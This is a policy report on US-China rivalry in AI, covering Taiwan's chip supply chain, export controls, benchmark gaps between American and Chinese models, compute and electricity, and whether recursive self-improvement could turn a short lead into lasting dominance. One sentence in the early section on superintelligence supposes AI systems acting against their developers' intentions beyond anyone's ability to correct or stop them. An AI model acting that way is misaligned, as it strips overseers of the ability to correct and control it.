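# The United States and China in AI: competition, collaboration or conflict, and the place of Taiwan

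## The rivalry over AI and the dispute over Taiwan: background

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. American companies build the strongest models. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that most observers put Chinese companies months, not years, behind. The American lead depends on chips from Taiwan, an island democracy that Beijing claims as its territory and that Washington arms. This dependence ties the AI rivalry to one of the world's most dangerous territorial disputes.

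Many people call the contest an AI race, meaning that each side speeds up its AI development because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that each built AI quickly for their own reasons, regardless of the other's pace, would not be in a race in this sense.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Later stages use examples of good answers and exercises that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming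 problems. The result is a very large file of numbers. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, as the leading American companies do with their best models, or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run, as several of the strongest Chinese developers do.

Training and running AI takes computing power (compute), data, talent and electricity. Specialised chips supply most of the compute. The same chips can train and run models, so a country with more of them can train bigger models and run more copies. Data includes text, code and, increasingly, the output of other models. A developer that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and gain some of that model's ability without repeating all the work behind it. Chinese developers face accusations of distilling American models. Talent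 means the researchers and engineers who find ways to get more out of the same chips. Electricity matters because the largest data centres draw as much power as a city.

A government can withhold advanced chips from a rival more easily than ideas or electricity. Chips are physical objects that very few factories in the world can make, while ideas travel with papers and with people who change jobs, and each country generates its own electricity.

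### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other Taiwanese firms then package the chips and build them into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and its American rival AMD relies on a similar group for its AI system, Helios. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first chip, which it designed with the American firm Broadcom. The main buyers of AI chips are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and AI developers.

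TSMC is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace. Another is ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC needs those machines to make its best chips. Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance also develop AI chips. Regulators in Beijing have considered banning the production of those chips at foreign foundries, so that China's AI industry would no longer depend on Taiwan.

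### Why chips became a matter of state

For years, American officials aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of rivals in sensitive technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that standard for advanced logic and memory chips in a speech on 16 September 2022. He argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depend on these chips. Biden had just signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research, more than the Manhattan Project cost in real terms.

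Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or services abroad, on advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China was using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. Time (2022) reported that American companies designed more than 95% of the advanced AI chips then in use in China, so the rules affected far more than the army and the police. The bureau's reasons were also narrower than Sullivan's. His aim of the largest possible lead in a foundational technology extends to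 chips for civilian uses, such as running a shopping assistant, and officials in Beijing had good grounds for thinking the controls served that aim.

The prospect of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, has since raised the stakes. It also brings the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Neither government can confine this danger to its rival. The terminology has become confusing because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the Chinese side agreed in September 2026 to use the term too. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026),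 from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the same agreements but called the technology AI throughout.

### Taiwan's position

Taiwan governs itself, and its 23.2 million people elect their own president and legislature. Its official name is still the Republic of China. Japan ruled the island from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of the mainland, took over. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the losing government retreated to Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, sets out this history in *Taiwan* (2026). The People's Republic has never controlled the island, as an earlier Congressional Research Service (2026) brief points out, but its leaders claim it. They say they would prefer to unify with Taiwan peacefully but insist on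 a right to use force.

For thirty years after 1949, Washington recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it recognised Beijing instead. In the accompanying joint statement, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. American diplomats chose wording that noted the claim without endorsing it. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to take any position on who holds sovereignty over the island. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations and, according to the Congressional Research Service, depends on its few diplomatic partners to speak for it there. American officials in Taipei work from the American Institute in Taiwan, formally a nonprofit corporation, which does much of the work of an embassy.

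The switch also ended a defence treaty that had been in force since 1955. Within months, Congress replaced part of it with the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), which requires the United States to supply Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself and makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist any use of force against the island. The Act counts boycotts and embargoes, as well as invasion, among the threats to peace in the region, but it does not commit the United States to fight. If Taiwan is threatened, the president and Congress are to "determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action", which could range from a protest to war.

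This deliberate vagueness is called strategic ambiguity. The usual argument for it is that a firm promise to fight might encourage a government in Taipei to declare independence and provoke a war, while a firm refusal might invite an attack. Without either assurance, both Taipei and Beijing have reason to be careful. The columnist Yang Hung-chi (楊宏基, 2026) gave a less flattering explanation in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, arguing that Washington stays vague so that neither side can constrain it and it can keep managing, bargaining over and postponing the issue.

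Ambiguity deters an attack only as long as planners in Beijing think American intervention is likely enough to fear, and a president's remarks can change that estimate. During the May 2026 summit in Beijing, President Trump told Fox News that he did not want to see Taiwan "go independent" and have Americans travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. He also described a delayed $14 billion arms package for the island as "a very good negotiating chip". American officials have insisted since then that nothing has changed, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June and the ambassador to China, David Perdue, in September. *Taipei official*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Perdue, and Sim's *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026) reports that the diplomat Michael DeSombre said the same.

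Their claim can be tested fairly well against the US wording on Taiwanese independence. The United States has long said that it "does not support" independence, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has pressed it to say that it opposes independence, which would put it on record against one of the outcomes. Trump kept to the old wording when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November, according to the Chinese government's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese government would have had every reason to report a concession. In polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwanese respondents expected the United States to send soldiers against a Chinese invasion and about half did not, according to *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

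### From the chip controls to Shenzhen

Five dates mark the recent course of the relationship:

- **October 2022:** the Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **October 2025, Busan:** Trump and Xi agree a trade truce, in which China suspends new controls on rare earths, metals that chips and weapons need, and the United States suspends a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025).
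- **May 2026, Beijing:** the two leaders adopt the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and set up boards for trade and investment.
- **September 2026, Washington:** they agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** they agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that another meeting is due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

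Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately, which are best read in pairs. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed aircraft, soybeans and beef but did not mention Taiwan or AI. In the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. Liu compared the two texts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* and concluded that both governments claimed stability, but that Washington meant calm conditions for business while Beijing meant a set of limits on how the United States competes.

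### Competition, collaboration and conflict

Commentators use "competition", "collaboration" and "conflict" so loosely that almost any event can seem to confirm whichever one a writer prefers. The words become useful when each is defined by conduct that an outsider can check.

| Description | What the governments do | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Each builds up its own strength or withholds help from the other | Export controls, subsidies, secrecy about models and research |
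| Collaboration | Each accepts a limit or a duty because the other accepts one too | Binding commitments, shared testing of AI models, inspections |
| Conflict | One harms the other, or threatens to, in order to force its hand or destroy what it has built | Coercion, sabotage, armed force |

By this test, talks are not yet collaboration. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September is for exchanging views, which leaves both free to do as they like. The incident channel comes closer, but Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what each government would have to tell the other. A commitment counts for more if it comes with verification, a way for one party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

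The border between competition and conflict is harder to draw, because trade restrictions fall on both sides of it. A government that intends to keep a restriction in place is denying its rival something, while one that offers to lift it in return for a concession is coercing its rival. China announced sweeping rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025 and suspended them about three weeks later, in exchange for Washington shelving its rule on affiliates. Whatever each government first intended, both measures ended up working as coercion, though it was mild and far short of a blockade. Theft of designs and unauthorised distillation are also hostile acts, but they count as competition here because they copy the rival's work without disabling it, as wrecking a data centre would. An attack of that kind would count as conflict.

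Competition, collaboration and conflict can go on at once in different domains. According to Xinhua's account of the September visit, American and Chinese police had been solving drug cases together, and the two militaries planned a memorandum on communicating in a crisis. Meanwhile, the chip controls stayed in place and China's intensified military operations around Taiwan continued. Liu calls this mixture "managed rivalry". In his reading of the Beijing summit, published in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan, a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit*, former White House official Rush Doshi found that the Chinese side accepts the word "competition" and wants to keep competition within limits. The Cold War also mixed rivalry with cooperation. Washington and Moscow built thousands of nuclear warheads against each other, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that let each side inspect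 the other's missile bases.

A single meeting shows little about the direction of relations between the United States and China, which has to be traced by comparing the same indicator at different dates. Trump and Xi hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs in Shenzhen. On 20 November, the day after their formal meeting, the broadcaster CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) analysts' warnings that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could undo the thaw. On AI safety, the two governments agreed in May that precautions matter and in September on a dialogue and a channel, a small move towards collaboration. On chips, Washington imposed controls in 2022, suspended one related rule in 2025 and added new curbs in 2026, so competition has generally tightened, with a pause. The trade truce does not yet indicate a direction, because it expires on 10 January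 2027.

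## What each government wants from AI, and how far apart they are

The Trump administration describes AI as a race and intends to win it. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan's opening lines, which Asia Times reproduced, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain commercial and military benefits. The ecosystem is the stack of chips, cloud services, models and applications that customers build on. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Many aim to lighten regulation, speed up permits for data centres and sell more American AI to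 friendly countries.

The contest for the largest AI ecosystem has no endpoint like the moon landing, because customers can switch suppliers and the leader can lose its place. The space race, which officials compared it to, is therefore a poor comparison.

The idea of a single finish line has come more from Congress's advisers, technology companies and Trump's remarks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote that recommendation alongside Trump's recent remark, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

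An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Counting mentions of superintelligence in American documents therefore no longer helps show what officials want.

### Beijing's plans

China's fullest recent statement of its aims is "AI Plus", a plan for putting AI to use that the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Officials set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in areas from scientific research and industry to consumer goods and public services. The plan does not specify how to measure uptake, so local officials have some freedom to declare success.

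For the five-year plan that began in 2026, the Communist Party's leadership asked for AI Plus across the whole economy and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies for which China still depends on foreign suppliers. Xi had set out the same two aims in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China's AI work should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. He admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and warned that AI brought unprecedented risks.

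Chinese leaders care about their country's rank in AI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a year later Xi described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. But the official documents give far more space to using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices than to building a machine smarter than any human.

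### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the supposed race to superintelligence is largely an American narrative. American politicians, executives and commentators describe two countries racing for a decisive advantage, although Chinese policy gives little sign of such a race. Whether or not the narrative is true, a legislator who believes that China is about to reach superintelligence first will think safety rules hold the United States back and will distrust an agreement with Beijing.

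This story also suits some of the people who repeat it. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta competes with those rivals. Rendall and colleagues also cite later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on technology companies' role in the story. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they stress "yet" because they fear that an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one.

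Statements from Chinese AI companies are evidence on the other side. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. These are the companies' ambitions, not the Politburo's, but much of the evidence that the United States is racing toward AGI also comes from executives, so a fair comparison has to count such statements for both countries or for neither.

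The Politburo told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean AGI or merely general-purpose models such as chatbots, and readers tend to choose the meaning that supports their argument. Beijing also set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan in early 2025. Both funds make sense for a government that wants superintelligence, and equally for one that wants widespread use of AI in factories and no dependence on American suppliers.

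The lack of an announced Chinese crash programme in AI proves little, since the Manhattan Project was secret too. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities might have done this to protect a secret programme, or because they worried that these people would be poached or arrested.

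The best evidence that China is not secretly racing to build superintelligence is that Chinese companies publish the weights of their models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published those of its strongest model in November 2026, so American laboratories could download and study it. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to allow that. The Chinese government could still restrict publication if Chinese models took the lead, because a leader gives up more by publishing than a follower does.

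Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore holds in a narrow form, since the Chinese government has not publicly made superintelligence a national goal, while prominent Americans have urged their government to do so. But China also competes. It is speeding up work on its own chips out of fear, though its fear is that Washington will cut off its supply. People in China also keep track of who is ahead. 佘 (2026) lamented in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an October column for the Chinese site Ifeng, that the top-ten lists had become a roll call of American models. After Moonshot's next release, the columnist declared in English, "China is back".

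### The gap between the best models

That release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the American frontier on 3 December 2026, by one careful count. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.

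The lag depends on the date chosen. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when it published the weights. A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so it rose in the month after 4 November even though Kimi did not get worse. None of these figures shows how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

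Raschka compares only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than 93 days. The comparison also leaves out Chinese models with unpublished weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and including them could narrow the gap. Among models that anyone can download, China leads by about three months, which few American politicians mention. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that closed models had passed 177 days earlier.

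On a second index from the same firm, the gap changed even faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists the ten tests behind the score, including coding, scientific problems and office work. According to 佘, the release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Within six weeks, newer American models were on sale, and by 4 December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points again.

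Longer-run averages give a steadier measure of the gap. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, whatever their country, an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

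Test results can overstate a model's ability if its developers trained it, on purpose or by accident, on the test questions or very similar ones. Private tests guard against this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a similar pattern in July 2026 when it examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

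| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (China) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Mythos Preview (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, public | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

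The drop on PortBench is weaker evidence of tuning than it would otherwise be, because the Chinese model also managed only about half of GPT-5.5's score on ExploitBench, whose problems are public. Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since hard tests show differences between models that are hidden on tests where nearly every model scores above 90%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 coded about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. However, outsiders cannot rerun that test because it is private, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls.

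CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In April it had tested DeepSeek V4 and found a lag of about eight months, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages are differences in scores, so nobody can convert them into time without knowing how fast the scores are rising. On an easy test where scores are already near the maximum, a 3% gap may represent half a year of work.

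A model can also be much better at some tasks than others, which a single average doesn't show. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of web-page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, released eight days after the launch, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

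Security services care most about hacking, so that result matters more to them than the coding contest. Even in hacking, the lag has been shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on exercises that require many steps in a row.

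### Compute and money

The American lead in compute is far larger than the lead in models. The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, which the American company xAI presented a month later, nearly 90 times as many. The largest estimate for a Chinese model in Epoch AI's 2025 figures is 1.5 × 10²⁵, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 used perhaps 33 times that. Epoch AI labels its Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 figures speculative, and it has no estimate for many leading American models.

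China's R1 and America's Grok 3 nevertheless both scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek had trained R1 to work through a problem at length before answering, which raises scores but uses more compute for each reply. The comparison still shows that the size of a training run is not very informative by itself. That measure leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and for serving customers, and it does not account for better methods or distillation.

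These figures are also modest evidence against a secret Chinese crash programme for superintelligence. Such a programme would need enormous training runs, and no known Chinese run in 2025 came near the size of the largest American ones. The evidence is only modest because chip controls could explain the difference just as well as a lack of interest.

Estimates of national totals are rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States held about 75% of the computing performance in its database and China about 15%. The database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose what they have. A count of chips installed in China would also leave out the computers Chinese companies rent abroad.

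Investment looks even more lopsided. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global. The previous year's index put private investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost twelve to one. These figures mostly count money that outsiders put into AI companies. They leave out government funds, which matter more in China, and spending from a company's own profits, such as the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba pledged in 2025 to spend on AI and cloud computing over three years. Engineers and buildings also cost less in China. The real ratio must be well below twelve to one, but no published figure corrects for all of these differences.

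American and Chinese laboratories have adapted to the resources they have. According to ChinaTechNews's summary of work by Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts, American companies use plentiful chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies look for efficiency and may give up some performance. Chinese models appeal partly because they are cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's comparison. But Artificial Analysis found that Kimi generated 150 million tokens, or word fragments, to complete the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million, so the saving on a finished task can be smaller than the price difference suggests.

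### Electricity, talent and use

China's clearest advantage is electricity. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than twice the American total, and added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. The advantage is smaller for AI than these national totals suggest, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses about nine terawatt-hours, around 0.2% of American generation. American companies lack power where and when they need it, because new plants, transmission lines and grid connections take years.

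Training a frontier model takes both chips and electricity, and the scarcer of the two sets the limit. A country can therefore lead in models while it struggles with power. In China chips are scarcer, so another power station does not produce a better model. In the United States power can be scarcer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. Plentiful power does let Chinese firms make up for weaker chips by running more of them, and it would matter much more if China obtained many more good chips.

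America's lead in AI talent depends heavily on Chinese graduates who choose to stay. MacroPolo, an American research group, looked at who wrote the strongest papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. About 47% of these researchers had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. The data predate the boom that ChatGPT started, and they omit researchers whose employers no longer let them publish. China has since led in research output, with 41% of the top papers in the AI Index, according to Caixin Global. The same index listed 50 notable models from American organisations and 30 from Chinese ones.

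Beijing says adoption is the contest it most wants to win, but the data on adoption are worse than for any other. An official Chinese survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of that year, against 28% in the United States. The official survey counts anyone who says they have used the technology, however rarely. Microsoft starts from activity on its own products and adjusts for their market share, which is unreliable in a country where most people use Chinese apps. Neither figure measures whether AI made anyone more productive.

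The evidence from factories is firmer. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and contain little of the AI that the laboratories compete over, but they give Chinese manufacturers long practice in rebuilding production around machines. A country with that practice could get more out of a three-month-old model than a rival gets out of the newest one, which would be enough for the goals in the AI Plus plan. But for a government that expects superintelligence, a three-month lead in AI models could matter more than a lead in robots.

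## Would the first country to build far more capable AI stay ahead?

A lead of three months, or even eight, matters most if its holder can make it permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals, including by preventing them from catching up. The lead must be enough for "complete world domination", so a country that was merely richer or better armed than the others would not qualify. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this advantage as the supposed prize of a race, and doubt that the first to build AGI would win it.

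### How a short lead could become permanent

The case for a lasting lead is a chain of five claims:

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research.
2. Progress accelerates because each generation of AI helps build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion.
3. A lead of months grows into a large gap in ability.
4. The gap brings military or economic dominance.
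5. The leader uses its dominance to stop the follower.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a Washington audience in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The essay predicted that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. It also compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

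Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more cautious version in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models. They might then make that lead last, he argued, because AI can help make smarter AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI's Sam Altman also thinks a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. In a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues, President Trump said the United States is ahead of China and all others "and will continue to do so", but gave no reason why the lead should last.

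### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It examined scores for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

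The estimate is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of the "before" period, March 2024 to October 2025. Including other companies' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much real research. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

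Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation must be the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

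Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the process. Automating one part may not speed up the whole by much. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to produce a new model, and AI makes the coding instantaneous, the whole process runs only one and a half times as fast. The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

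On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not contradict the October finding, because "recursive self-improvement" here also covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. The company had launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October, but a busy launch schedule is poor evidence that abilities are improving faster. The interview gave no figure for the speed-up, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's investigation.

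Better measurements may not arrive soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Experts already disagreed widely at a July 2025 workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some participants saw AI's role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubling at one leading laboratory seems like more than a mundane extension, though it is not yet an explosion.

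Whether accelerating AI research becomes an explosion depends on how much progress each further doubling of research speed takes. If a year of progress at the original pace doubles the speed, the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of doublings would fit within two years, though in reality some limit would intervene. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes 12 months, and research accelerates steadily without exploding. If the requirement grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

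Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes an intelligence explosion harder to dismiss. Still, a doubling observed over about a year cannot establish how much progress the next doubling will need.

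### What a six-month lead would be worth

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader on the same path, and AI triples the pace of research for any developer whose systems reach a certain level of ability. The table shows progress in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the leader crossed the threshold | Leader | Follower | Gap in progress | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
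| 0 | at the threshold | 6 short of it | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 past it | 3 short of it | 12 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 past it | at the threshold | 18 | 6 months |
| 12 | 36 past it | 18 past it | 18 | 6 months |

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it crosses a threshold beyond which research runs three times as fast. It then makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower crosses too. That is roughly the distance between DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, and the American models of mid-2026. The gap in progress then stops growing, and the follower is still six calendar months behind. As long as both stay on the same path, the gap equals whatever the leader achieved in the past six months. It widens if research speeds up further and shrinks to six months' worth if research returns to its old pace.

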